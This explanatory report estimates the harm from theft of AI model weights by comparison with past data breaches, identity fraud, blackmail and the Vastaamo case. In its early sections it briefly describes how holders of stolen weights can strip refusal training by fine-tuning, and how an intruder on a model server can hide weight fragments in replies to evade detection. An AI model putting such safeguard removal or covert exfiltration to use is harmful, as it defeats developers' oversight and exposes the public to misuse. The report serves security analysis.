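# What the harms from past data leaks suggest about the theft of AI model weights

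## Model weights, data breaches and the path from theft to harm

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. AI companies guard the weights of frontier models (those at or near the highest level of capability of their time) the way other firms guard trade secrets, and both companies and governments worry about what a thief could do with a copy. Very few such thefts have come to light, so there is almost no direct evidence of their effects. Evidence about other kinds of stolen information is plentiful, because criminals and spies have been taking customer records, hacking tools and industrial designs for decades, and researchers have measured at least part of the damage. People therefore use these cases to estimate the effects of weight theft, though the analogy may not hold.

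### What weights are

A large language model, the kind of AI behind most chatbots, is a very long calculation. It converts text into numbers, passes them through layers of connected units, and predicts the next piece of text. The weights are numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as the repeated adjustment of the weights using examples. Engineers do not write them by hand. Everything the model can do, from translating a letter to finding a flaw in a program, depends on its weights.

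Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it and pays only to run it. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, studied how AI companies might protect their weights, and focused on weights because they combine the data, computing power and improvements in method that went into training. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write (four tokens make about three words). At those prices, GPT-4's training budget would have paid for about 12 trillion words of output.

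The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of layers and connections into which the weights fit. RAND expects the architecture to be harder to keep secret than the weights, since an engineer can memorize it and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights.

### Using a model and holding it

Most people who use AI have no access to the model's weights. They type into an app, or their software sends requests to the developer over the internet. The weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and users receive only the answers.

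That arrangement makes most safeguards possible, meaning the measures that limit what users can do with a model. Developers filter inputs and outputs, monitor for abuse, ban accounts and train the model to refuse certain requests. Only the refusal training is in the weights. The filters, monitoring and bans belong to the service around the model, so a copied file does not include them. Refusal training also does not hold up well against someone who has the file. Bengio and colleagues explain that a malicious holder can undo it with fine-tuning, a short further round of training on chosen examples, or can delete the code that blocks harmful uses.

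Some developers release open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, which anyone may download. A stolen closed model would be similar, but Bengio and colleagues point out that it might have none of the precautions a careful publisher takes. A developer who plans to release a model can remove dangerous material from the training data and have outside auditors test the model first. There is less reason to do this when the weights are meant to stay private, because safeguards in the service around the model are supposed to prevent misuse.

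Unlike stolen weights, stolen access to a model can be revoked. In what security researchers call LLMjacking, criminals steal a paying customer's login tokens and run a hosted model at the customer's expense. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's incident responders saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations. The victims ended the theft by revoking the tokens.

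### Getting in, taking a copy, using it

A data breach is unauthorised access to, or release of, information that an organisation holds. Its size is usually measured in records, where a record is the data held about one person or one account. Both terms are imprecise. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), a digest of the telecommunications company's yearly study of security incidents, uses "breach" only for "confirmed disclosure—not just potential exposure" of data. The web page introducing the full study, Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), requires only that unauthorised people gain access. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2024 Data Breach Report* (2025), from an American nonprofit that helps victims, counts either access or removal.

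These differences matter because the same word covers three separate events, each of which can happen without the next: someone gets into a system, someone copies what is there, and someone uses the copy.

A security incident does not always lead to a confirmed breach. Verizon examined more than 31,000 incidents, of which more than 22,000 were confirmed breaches. In finance, only 1,300 of 3,809 incidents ended in confirmed disclosure of data, compared with 1,438 of 1,492 in healthcare. Some of the other incidents were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service to knock it offline but take no data. Verizon also warns that reporting rules differ between industries, which partly explains the contrast. The Identity Theft Resource Center has a separate category, data exposure, for personal information left open to outsiders with no evidence that anyone accessed it. In 2024 it recorded 18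 exposures, which led to about 100 million notices to individuals.

The same organisation distinguishes identity *theft*, which is taking personal information, from identity *fraud*, which is using it. Everyday speech and many headlines about breaches don't make this distinction.

The middle step, exfiltration, means moving stolen data out of the victim's systems. A million names with identity numbers fit in a few tens of megabytes, and nobody would notice the traffic. Frontier weights run to terabytes, which RAND expects to make copying easier to spot or stop. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adds that defenders also benefit because a model server does predictable work and sends out mostly text. But the paper also notes that users make an enormous number of legitimate calls to a model every day, and an intruder who controls the server can hide pieces of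 the weights in the replies.

Victims often learn about the three events in order, weeks apart. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, disclosed in early October 2026 that someone had used its internal credentials to get into customer accounts. On 9 November it added that the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of those accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The article does not mention the third event, use of the models.

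"Theft" and "leak" also mean different things. A theft is a deliberate taking without permission. A leak, in ordinary speech, is any escape of material beyond the people its owner meant to have it, whether through a thief, a careless employee or a disgruntled one. (The Identity Theft Resource Center uses the word more narrowly, for large collections of low-risk personal data left unprotected.) A thief can keep a stolen file private for years, as an intelligence service would prefer to do, or post it, which makes the theft a leak as well. In either case the owner still has the original and so may not know that anything was taken.

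### From theft to harm

The path from a theft to its harm has five links, and they multiply:

**expected harm = chance of theft × chance that someone uses the material × number of uses × harm per use × share of the harm that the victim cannot undo**

The second link covers the thief and anyone who later buys, steals or downloads the material from the thief. The last link covers what the victim, or a bank or software maker acting for the victim, can do afterwards, such as cancelling a card, changing a password or fixing the flaw that a stolen hacking tool exploits.

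In an invented example, a shop holds a million payment-card records, and the chance that a thief takes them in a given year is 10 per cent. If they are stolen, there is a one-half chance that someone tries to use them. Those who do charge $200 to each of 20,000 cards, and the banks block or reverse three quarters of the total. The expected harm is 0.1 × 0.5 × 20,000 × $200 × 0.25, or $50,000 a year, which is five cents a record. The share of stolen cards that carry a fraudulent charge, here 2 per cent, is the conversion rate, and a good deal of research goes into measuring it for personal records. A thief who takes model weights holds a single item and can use it as many times as their computing power and interest allow.

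"Harm per use" has to mean marginal harm, the harm a theft adds beyond what the thief could already do with publicly available tools. If a criminal uses a stolen model to write scam emails that a free model would have written equally well, the theft adds no harm in that case. The size of closed models' lead over open ones therefore matters a great deal, and that lead has been shrinking. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated it at less than a year, though a comparison of public models leaves out any that companies have built but not released. Bengio and colleagues also give a reason not to rely too heavily on marginal harm: a series of steps can each add an acceptable amount of harm and still produce a large total.

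The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), by a committee advising the US government, traces this multiplication to nineteenth-century forecasts of flooding on the Thames. The standard version is risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. For a flood, threat is how often the river reaches a given height, vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails at that height, and consequence is the damage if it fails. The five links above combine threat and vulnerability into the chance of theft and split consequence into the other four. The committee found the method close to the state of the art for floods and earthquakes, although even mature work of this kind commonly gives answers uncertain by a factor of three to ten.

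For terrorism, the same committee accepted the formula as a way to break risk into parts but rejected it as a way to calculate that risk. It objected that the factors depend on one another and that people react, and both objections also apply to theft.

The first problem is that multiplying the average chance of theft by the average chance of use can misstate the risk. Suppose half of an AI company's would-be attackers are criminals and half are state agencies. The criminals have a 2 per cent chance of stealing the weights and, if they succeed, a 10 per cent chance of putting them to serious use, since few of them have the hardware. The state agencies have a 20 per cent chance of theft and a 90 per cent chance of use. The averages are 11 per cent for theft and 50 per cent for use, which multiply to 5.5 per cent. The true risk is 9.1 per cent, because the attackers who can steal the weights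 are mostly the ones who can use them. Now suppose a second company's attackers are all alike, with a 12 per cent chance of theft and a 55 per cent chance of use, so that its risk is 6.6 per cent. Multiplying the averages makes the second company look riskier, when the first is. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) makes the general point that correlations the formula omits can reverse its rankings. The second link should therefore be read throughout as the chance of use *given that this kind of thief has succeeded*.

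The second objection has no such cure. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argues that putting probabilities on the acts of an intelligent opponent, instead of modelling how the opponent adapts, can give ambiguous or plainly mistaken answers. For example, a company that locks up its weights may push rivals towards distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities without obtaining its weights. American security agencies said in September 2026 that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, as reported in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Lowering the probability of the first link in the chain can therefore change the probabilities of the others. The chain is still useful as a list of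 things to find out and as a check on arguments that skip one of them, but a total computed from it deserves much less trust.

### Four kinds of stolen material

Direct evidence is lacking on the later links between weight theft and harm. RAND counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, and Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. That is too few cases to estimate how often theft leads to harm. The estimate has to draw on other kinds of stolen goods, each of which resembles weights in a different way.

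The harms from stolen personal records are the best measured, because breaches are common and because banks and victims count their losses. A record does nothing by itself, but it helps a criminal impersonate somebody. Hacking tools are more like weights, since a stolen tool works for whoever runs it and a copy works as well as the original. But the tools become less useful as software makers repair the flaws they depend on. Like weights, industrial designs such as the plans for an aircraft or a chip are expensive to create and attract the interest of states. Their theft also raises the question of whether the thief has the skill and equipment to turn a plan into a product. The closest comparison is with AI models that have already leaked or that their developers gave away, though most of these were less capable than the models that now worry people.

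### Two intuitions

People who come to this subject from ordinary cybersecurity are likely to expect little harm from one more theft. *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (Identity Theft Resource Center, 2026) counts 3,321 data compromises reported by US organisations in 2025 and another 1,803 in the first half of 2026. The notices sent out in 2024 were enough to give every American adult about five, and someone who has received five without losing money has some reason not to worry about a sixth. Criminals also already hold more personal data than they can use, so each new theft adds less than the one before, an effect known as saturation. By the same reasoning, a stolen AI model would add little to the many already available for free, and most uses of it would be mundane.

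Much of the harm is hard to trace, which weakens this view. Fraud victims rarely know which breach, if any, supplied their data. James Lee, president of the Identity Theft Resource Center, takes the same rising totals as a sign of "a lot of identity scams and fraud" to come.

The opposite view is that weight theft could cause serious harm because the thief would have the model itself. RAND calls weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company and says that compromising them would give an attacker "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Bengio and colleagues add that a thief would face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that lead companies to deploy their models with care. On this view, a single stolen copy of a sufficiently capable model, which could not be recovered, could do enough harm to outweigh all the past thefts that caused no harm. Nobody has observed such harm,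 so estimates of the harm per use come from tests and forecasts, whereas those for stolen cards come from bank statements.

The two views disagree less about typical thefts than about rare ones, and on rare ones the breach figures are less reassuring than they first appear. Five of the 3,158 compromises in 2024 accounted for 83 per cent of all the notices. Although notices measure size rather than harm, the skew shows how easily a sample can miss rare, extreme cases. A random sample of 100 of that year's compromises would have had about an 85 per cent chance of including none of the five.

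## How stolen personal records turn into fraud

To turn a million stolen customer records into money, criminals must make the data readable and pick out the useful part, sell it or use it themselves, find out which records still open an account, impersonate the people described in them, and move the money where no bank can recover it. Records drop out at every step, and how much fraud another million records can add depends on which step loses the most.

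### Sorting and sale

Many lost records never reach anyone who wants them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, cites in *Personal Information* (2007) a research firm's analysis of 70 breaches. In 48 of them, thieves seemed to be after the data. In another 11, they stole something else, such as a laptop to resell, and in the last 11, somebody lost the records.

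Stolen passwords often need work before anyone can use them. A careful website stores only hashes, the scrambled output of a calculation that nobody can run backwards. A thief can still run millions of likely passwords through the same calculation and look for matches. Salting, which means adding random characters to each password before scrambling it, makes this far harder. For *Data Breaches, Phishing, or Malware?* (2017), Thomas, Li and colleagues, most of them at Google, collected 1.9 billion usernames and passwords that had leaked from thousands of websites and were circulating among criminals. They tried 3.4 billion guesses on the hashed passwords and recovered 36 per cent of them. They recovered none of the 69 million from Dropbox or the 73 million from Tumblr, because the leaked files lacked the salts. Even so, 76 per cent of the passwords in the whole collection ended up readable,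 mostly because they were already in plain text.

Large collections of stolen logins circulate privately first. Thomas and colleagues found 1.8 billion logins in 258 files on members-only forums, but only 123 million in 3,527 publicly available files. Many of the big leaks dated from 2012 to 2014 and took years to become public.

Stolen bank logins are offered for a small fraction of the accounts' face value. In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2012), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research mention logins with a face value of $10 million on offer for $500, and a count by the security firm Symantec of accounts worth $5.3 billion on offer for $163 million. They take 5 per cent of face value as a loose upper limit on the price. A thief who knew how to empty an account would have no reason to sell the login so cheaply. Florêncio and Herley conclude that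 stealing a password is easier than getting the money out.

The price evidence is weaker than it looks, partly for reasons the two researchers give themselves. They knew of no published account of a completed sale, and posting a false offer costs nothing. But if many listings are false, a low asking price is also weak evidence of what a working login is worth. In earlier work they had blamed the low prices on cheats, who reduce what buyers will pay honest sellers, and that explanation doesn't require cashing out to be hard.

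### Trying the passwords

People reuse passwords, so criminals try leaked usernames and passwords on other websites, a technique called credential stuffing. *The 23andMe Data Breach* (2025) analyses its use against the genetic-testing company 23andMe.

Most leaked passwords don't open their owners' other accounts. Thomas and colleagues matched their collection of leaked passwords to 751 million Google accounts and found that the leaked password still opened 51.8 million of them, or 6.9 per cent. The true rate of reuse was probably higher, since Google had already forced some of these users to reset their passwords, and some of the matched usernames may have belonged to different people. A criminal can also try variations on an old password. *The 23andMe Data Breach* reports an experiment in which neural networks trained on similar passwords got into 16 per cent of test accounts in fewer than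 1,000 attempts, though a site that blocks repeated failures would stop most such attacks.

A correct password may not be enough either, because Google challenges or blocks logins from unfamiliar devices or places. Thomas and colleagues compared how often criminals took over accounts whose working password had been stolen in different ways. The odds of a takeover were about 12 times those of a random Google account if the password came from a data breach, and 463 times if the user had typed it into a fake login page. Most ready-made kits for building such pages also record the victim's location, which helps the thief imitate the victim's usual login. Only 3.8 per cent of people in the breach files had a postal or internet address exposed.

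Two years later Google (2019) published results from a browser extension, installed by some 650,000 volunteers, that warned people when they signed in with a password from a known breach. In the first month it flagged 316,000 of 21 million sign-ins, or 1.5 per cent. Because this is a share of sign-ins rather than of leaked passwords, it doesn't show that reuse had fallen since 2017. ITPro's *Google: 1.5% of all login attempts use compromised passwords* reports that only 26 per cent of the people warned changed their password, and that 60 per cent of the new passwords could withstand guessing, which implies that about one warned user in six ended up with a sound new password.

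### Passing for the victim

Criminals can use a stolen password to get into an existing account. With a name, a birth date and a Social Security number, they can also open new accounts in the victim's name, which victims usually find slower and more expensive to put right. This works because lenders accept these details as proof of identity. Lohstroh (2018), in *Why the Equifax Breach Should Not Have Mattered*, calls this the real fault, since the details are easy to copy and were never properly secret. He cites research on sixteen cases of identity fraud, in almost all of which a business had approved an application with enough errors that it should have raised suspicion. He argues that businesses tolerate this because strict checks turn away real customers and others bear much of the cost of mistakes. After a breach like the one in 2017 at Equifax, a credit-reporting agency that lost the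 data of about 147 million Americans, card issuers can replace stolen card numbers, but nobody can replace a birth date.

Criminals prefer spending on stolen card numbers to opening new accounts, which Secret Service officials told GAO takes much more effort. The Secret Service, FBI and postal investigators also said that new-account fraud often begins with papers taken from a family's rubbish rather than with a breach.

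### Getting the money out

In the United States, a Federal Reserve rule, Regulation E, limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if the consumer reports it within two days of discovery. *Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) uses this rule to argue that a password is not enough to send money out of a bank account in a way that nobody can trace or reverse. If it were, any customer could send their savings to a second account of their own, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks still promise refunds, so such transfers must be hard to make, and just as hard for a thief with the password as for the customer.

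Thieves get round this with money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on, often believing they have a real job handling payments. Florêncio and Herley give the example of a $9,000 transfer. The thief uses the stolen password to send the money from the victim's account to the mule's. The mule keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 abroad, in person and with a signature, so the payment cannot be reversed. When the victim complains, the bank refunds the $9,000 and takes it back from the mule. This leaves the thief with $8,100 and the mule $8,100 in debt. If the mule cannot pay, a bank absorbs the loss.

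On this account, the supply of mules limits fraud. Torpig, a network of infected computers, collected 8,310 bank logins in ten days, a pace of about 300,000 a year. Most mules complete only one transfer before a bank notices. Cisco, the network equipment company, estimated that the ratio of stolen logins to available mule capacity was as high as 10,000 to one. Florêncio and Herley conclude that a small cut in password theft would not reduce fraud, because mules would still empty as many accounts.

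Criminals' choice of targets fits this picture. In 2007, 40 per cent of fake login sites imitated PayPal, which lets strangers pay each other. Fidelity and three other large investment firms together drew less than 1 per cent, although Fidelity alone managed $1.3 trillion. Customers of such firms rarely send money out, so an unusual payment stands out. Banks also recover much of the stolen money. In five thefts from small organisations that Florêncio and Herley list, thieves took about $5 million in total and the banks blocked or reversed about $4 million.

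The argument is explicitly limited to American consumers' bank accounts. A criminal with card numbers can buy goods without a money mule. In one case that GAO describes, a call-centre worker allegedly got into at least 35 customers' accounts and bought about $65,000 of gift cards. Cryptocurrency has since given thieves another way to make irreversible payments, so the shortage of mules probably limits fraud less now than it did in 2010. Still, the number of stolen records is a poor guide to the amount of fraud when something other than records is scarce.

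### What investigators could trace

GAO looked for fraud that followed the 24 largest breaches reported in the news media from January 2000 to June 2005. It interviewed the organisations involved and, in some cases, investigators, and read court papers and press reports. Three breaches seemed to have led to fraud on existing accounts and one to the opening of new accounts. GAO found no clear evidence of identity theft after 18 others and could not tell for the remaining two.

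Even in the four confirmed cases, the rate of fraud can be uncertain. In the case involving new accounts, criminals posing as legitimate customers obtained records on about 162,000 people from ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal information. Law enforcement officials said as many as 2,900 of those people had accounts opened in their names, while ChoicePoint cited indictments that suggested 46. The share of people affected was therefore as much as 1.8 per cent by the officials' figure, or 0.03 per cent by ChoicePoint's. At CardSystems, a payment processor, 24 banks reported more than $13 million in fraudulent charges. The company admitted to 239,000 compromised accounts, while federal regulators alleged tens of millions, so the loss per account was either over $50 or less than $1. The other two confirmed cases were DSW, a shoe retailer, and CD Universe, an online music shop.

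The count of four breaches in 24 that led to fraud is a minimum, because fraud is often hard to trace to its source. In about 65 per cent of the identity theft complaints made to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over an eleven-month period, the victim did not know or did not say how the criminal had got the information. Victims who think they know may be wrong, since people who have received a breach notice tend to blame it for any odd charge. Investigators told GAO that thieves sometimes hold data for a year or more before using it. It is also harder to link one victim's loss to one stolen file when the breach is very large. In some of the 18 apparently harmless breaches, forensic work showed that nobody had opened the data. In others, the company knew of no fraud but admitted that it could not be sure.

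GAO also reviewed three private estimates of how often stolen records lead to fraud, and did not fully trust any of them. One, based on four breaches and counting only new accounts, was at most 0.10 per cent. Another firm projected 0.8 per cent. In a survey, 3 per cent of people who had received a breach notice, only 33 people, believed they had suffered identity theft as a result.

### Laws that make companies tell

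Much of this evidence exists only because states began to require companies to report breaches. California passed the first such law in 2002, and at least 36 states had one by 2007. Supporters expect the laws to push companies to improve their security to avoid an embarrassing announcement, and to let customers who hear about a breach close accounts or check their credit reports. GAO heard from companies that had encrypted data or restricted access to it after the laws passed. It also suggested that publicity may deter thieves from using data that investigators are likely to be watching. The evidence that notices help customers is weaker. Half of the people in a 2005 survey who had received a notice did nothing, and 52 per cent found the letter hard to understand. Companies in another survey reported an average cost of $1.4 million per breach for letters, call centres, lawyers and other expenses.

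In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti compared states that adopted disclosure laws at different times. Using FTC complaints from 2002 to 2009, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6 per cent on average. The effect may be somewhat larger, since the laws could also prompt more people to complain. Even a perfect notice can prevent only fraud that starts with a breach and that the recipient can stop.

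### Counting victims

If individual crimes can't be traced to breaches, researchers can instead check whether identity theft rises nationally after a large breach. Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu (2026) do this in more detail than any earlier study in *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches*. They pooled all six waves of a US government survey on identity theft, from 2008, 2012, 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2021, and had 41,091 victims after removing failed attempts. Weighting each respondent by the number of Americans that person represents gives national totals of 11.7 million victims in the 2008 wave and 23.9 million in 2021. They took their list of breaches from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, an American nonprofit, and filled gaps from health-department and state records. More than a third of the 39,794 incidents still had no known size, so the researchers assigned them modest estimates.

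They then selected every breach of at least 10 million records and merged those that fell within three months of one another, which left 19 events. For each, they compared the median number of victims per month in the six months before with the median in a six-month window afterwards. To check whether chance could explain the pattern, they used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the 19 differences by size and compares the ranks of the rises with those of the falls. They repeated the test with the later window starting at different points from zero to eight months after the breach.

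The rise in identity theft was statistically significant when the window began one or two months after a breach, at about 175,000 to 190,000 extra victims a month, but not when it began later. Alkarmi and colleagues ran the same test on months without a large breach as a control and found no significant rise. The timing also supports a link to the breaches. Identity theft was growing over the whole period, and that trend alone should have made the gap clearer as the window moved later, but the gap faded. However, they tried nine starting points, and two significant results out of nine are weaker evidence than one planned test would have been.

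A more serious problem is that the survey did not cover every month. Alkarmi and colleagues filled in the months between waves by assuming a constant rate of growth. Their estimate for Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor that reported a breach of about 130 million records in January 2009, compares late 2008 with the spring and summer of 2009. No survey covered the later period, which fell between the 2008 and 2012 waves. The reported rise is 88,956 victims a month, but steady growth from the 2008 total to the 2012 total would add something like 60,000 between the two periods even without a breach.

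### Conversion rates and an example

Alkarmi and colleagues also wanted a long-run figure, because stolen records stay in circulation. They treat all breached records as a pool whose value fades, and assume that a record loses 20 per cent of its remaining value each month. If M is the number of records newly exposed in a month, the pool in month t is

**D(t) = M(t) + 0.8 × M(t−1) + 0.8² × M(t−2) + …**

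Suppose companies lose 10 million records in January, none in February and 5 million in March. In March, the January records are discounted to 0.64 of their number, or 6.4 million, so the pool is 11.4 million discounted records. The conversion rate is the number of identity theft victims that month for every 100,000 records in the pool. If there were 114,000 victims in March, the rate would be 1,000.

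The researchers fitted a curve to these rates over time, with t counted in months from January 2008:

**ln C(t) = 0.000141t² − 0.0515t + 11.49**

The projection for a single breach starts two months after it, multiplies the records still "fresh" each month by that month's victim rate, and adds up the results through the end of 2021. For Equifax in September 2017, 94 million of the 147 million records are still fresh in November. At about 1,580 victims per 100,000, that gives 1.49 million victims. In December, 75 million fresh records at a rate of about 1,550 add another 1.17 million. The projected total is 6.95 million.

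| Breach | Records | Conversion rate quoted, per 100,000 discounted records | Extra victims in the six-month window | Projected victims to 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartland, January 2009 | 130 million | 75,205 | 534,000 (0.4% of records) | 171.8 million (132%) |
| Target, December 2013 | 40 million | 7,841 | 358,000 (0.9%) | 5.49 million (14%) |
| Equifax, September 2017 | 147 million | 1,001 | 1.08 million (0.7%) | 6.95 million (4.7%) |

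The Heartland projection cannot be right, because it has more victims than records. It implies about 40 million victims in the first month it counts, compared with 11.7 million in the whole 2008 survey. The printed curve also doesn't reproduce the quoted rates; it gives about 53,700, 5,100 and 1,650. The error starts with the rate, which is all identity theft in the country divided by the pool of known breached records, so even fraud from a stolen wallet is attributed to the pool. Few breaches are listed for the early years, which makes the pool small and the rate very high. The curve then applies that rate to 130 million new records. Yet once those records are in the pool, roughly a million victims a month is fewer than 1,000 per 100,000, not 75,205. The quoted rate is probably high because it is averaged over six months, including months before Heartland's records were added.

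Alkarmi and colleagues present the long-run numbers as upper bounds, but for Heartland the bound is too high to be useful. They put its social cost at $179.1 billion, while settlements came to $107 million. The assumed 20 per cent monthly decay matters less than it might seem, because a slower decay would enlarge the pool and lower the rate to match. But they apply the same decay to every kind of record, and a year-old Social Security number has surely kept more than 7 per cent of its value.

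The six-month figures are more believable in size. All three are under 1 per cent of the records taken, in the same range as the private estimates that GAO had doubted. It is unclear whether the breaches caused those extra victims, since about 74 per cent of victims in the survey could not say how their information was taken, and only 3.7 per cent named a breach at a company or employer.

### Equifax as a test case

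The link between breach and fraud is most doubtful for Equifax. The rise after that breach was the largest of the three, at 179,889 victims a month. But American prosecutors later charged members of the Chinese military with the theft, and there is no public evidence that anyone sold the data. If the data never reached criminals, it cannot have caused a million cases of fraud in half a year.

The rise would then need another explanation, and there are several possible ones. The breach list records when a breach was reported, and the news about Equifax led many people to check their credit reports and bank statements, where some would have found fraud that had started earlier. The later window ran from November to April, through Christmas shopping and tax season, while the earlier one ran from March to August. Other stolen data was also circulating at the time. The survey also shows little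 sign of a surge, since the national total fell from 25.6 million victims in the 2016 wave to 23.5 million in 2018.

This means that Alkarmi and colleagues' "lower bound" of $263.8 million for Equifax is not a lower bound on the harm the breach did through identity theft, because that harm would be zero if nobody used the data for fraud. It doesn't refute the average across 19 events, which doesn't depend on Equifax alone.

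### Saturation

Alkarmi and colleagues interpret the 75-fold fall in quoted conversion rates between Heartland and Equifax as saturation, with each new record worth less than the last. They also point to the short-term costs, which were $592.7 million for Heartland and only $263.8 million for Equifax, a larger breach. But the cost fell because each victim lost less. Equifax produced twice as many extra victims as Heartland, and slightly more per stolen record. That leaves the long-run rate as the evidence for saturation, and this rate would fall anyway as the breach list became more complete.

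The idea is still plausible, and two mechanisms could explain it. The first is that a new breach mostly exposes people whose details have already leaked. Alkarmi and colleagues model this by multiplying the share of people not yet exposed by exp(−1.4 × records ÷ population) after each breach. The 1.4 combines an allowance for unreported breaches with an assumption that 80 per cent of records would belong to new people if nobody had been exposed before. In this model, a first breach of 100 million records in a population of 250 million exposes 43 per cent of people. An identical second breach adds 24 percentage points and a third adds 14. When the researchers counted newly exposed people instead of records, the number of victims per newly exposed person stayed roughly level over the years.

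The other mechanism is the cash-out limit. If mules or other resources are scarce, extra records bring no extra fraud, even when they describe people whose data has never leaked before. Fraud would then stay flat until criminals found a faster way to get paid, at which point the old records would become useful again. If repetition is the cause instead, a breach of new kinds of data would be as dangerous as before. The survey results fit both mechanisms, because in both cases the number of victims grows more slowly than the number of records.

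### Losses per victim

Over the same years, the average cost of identity theft to its victims fell sharply. Alkarmi and colleagues add up the money victims never got back, the hours they spent sorting things out (priced at the average wage), legal fees and medical care. In 2021 dollars, the average cost per victim was $1,110 in 2008, $853 in 2014, $245 in 2016 and $296 in 2021. Most of the drop between 2014 and 2016 came from unrecovered money, which fell from $663 to $116. These are averages, and most victims lost no money.

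Chip cards are the obvious explanation. A criminal who has the data from a magnetic stripe can write it onto a blank card and use it in shops, but cannot easily copy a chip. In October 2015 the big card networks changed their rules so that whichever side had not adopted chips, the shop or the card issuer, would pay for fraud with counterfeit cards. In-person card fraud in the United States fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016. Visa reported that by June 2017 counterfeit fraud had fallen by 66 per cent at shops that accepted chips. Criminals moved to online purchases, where refunds are quicker because the customer still has the card and the bank can often see from the location that someone else placed the order. Banks were also getting better at detecting fraud in general.

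It is unclear how much of the drop these changes explain. The government redesigned the survey in 2016, increasing the number of households by 41 per cent and changing the survey weights, and average losses also fell that year in categories unrelated to cards. In the earlier, smaller samples, a few very large losses could pull up the average.

The number of victims rose from 17.6 million in 2014 to 25.6 million in 2016, even as the estimated national cost fell from $15.0 billion to $6.3 billion. Chips in payment cards don't protect Social Security numbers. Among victims who had been told of a breach, those whose Social Security number was exposed bore an average cost of $337 in 2021, compared with $156 for the others, largely because of the hours spent dealing with government agencies and credit bureaus.

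## Blackmail, espionage and other harms that fraud figures miss

The losses counted so far are those of people whose details a criminal used to get money or credit. These figures leave out a patient whose therapy notes are on the internet, or an official whom a foreign intelligence service has decided to follow. Little money may change hands in such cases, so the harm would look close to zero if measured by fraud alone.

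### Intimate data

Ashley Madison is a dating website for people seeking affairs. In July 2015 intruders calling themselves the Impact Team threatened to expose its users unless its owner, Avid Life Media, shut the site down. The company refused, and in August the intruders posted the details of about 36 million accounts. According to OAIC's *Joint investigation of Ashley Madison* (2016), an inquiry by the Australian and Canadian privacy commissioners, the files held email addresses, hashed passwords, profiles that included users' descriptions of their sexual preferences and, for some paying customers, real names and billing addresses. The company did not generally store full card numbers, so the files were of little use for card fraud.

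The leaked Ashley Madison files were useful for blackmail. The privacy commissioners heard from victims and the press about emails that threatened to tell relatives or employers unless the recipient paid. Linklaters' *The muah.ai data breach*, a law firm's note on a later leak, quotes a demand for $2,500 in bitcoin. The blackmailers did not need any connection to the Impact Team, which leaked the files, because anyone could use them once they were public. The extortion is well established, but the leak's link to the gravest reported consequence, two suicides in Toronto, is less certain. BetaKit's *Joint investigation with Canadian privacy commissioner finds Ashley Madison violated privacy laws* describes them as "associated with" the leak, which does not show that the leak caused them.

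The leak could also hurt people who had never used the site. Avid Life Media did not check that users gave their own email addresses, so an address in the files did not show that its owner had signed up. The commissioners pointed out that damaging information, "correct or not", can affect a person indefinitely. The company sent takedown notices, and many websites complied, which made the files harder for casual searchers to find.

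The evidence is much better for Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, because criminal courts examined the case. In November 2018 a hacker downloaded a database of about 33,000 patients, including notes on their visits. Nothing became public for almost two years. In September 2020 the company received a demand for 40 bitcoin, worth about €366,000, and did not pay. According to the charges set out in the Finnish district court's judgment, Länsi-Uudenmaan käräjäoikeus' *Tuomio R 23/3965* (2024), the hacker posted 100 patients' records on 21 October and another 100 the next day, and on 23 October a program meant to release 100 a day released the whole database at once by mistake.

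A day later, patients began to receive messages demanding €200 or €500 in cryptocurrency to keep their records off the internet. The records were already online, so paying could hardly protect anyone. The charges cover 20 patients who paid, about 0.1 per cent of the total, and 20,745 who did not. Together, the 20 cannot have paid more than €10,000, which makes the crime trivial by the measure used for stolen cards.

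About 24,000 people filed criminal complaints, according to Newsday. The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach* reports that the court of appeal found the crimes had caused exceptional harm to especially vulnerable people. In February 2026 that court upheld every conviction against Aleksanteri Kivimäki and raised his prison sentence to six years and eleven months, according to the Finnish news service MTV Uutiset. In July the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal, and Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026) reports that the police are looking for Kivimäki, who has denied the attack throughout. A second man is on trial for aiding the attempted extortion. Prosecutors want a suspended sentence of just under 18 months, according to Suomenmaa's *Syyttäjä vaatii ulkomaalaismiehelle ehdollista vankeutta Vastaamon kiristysjutussa*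 (2026).

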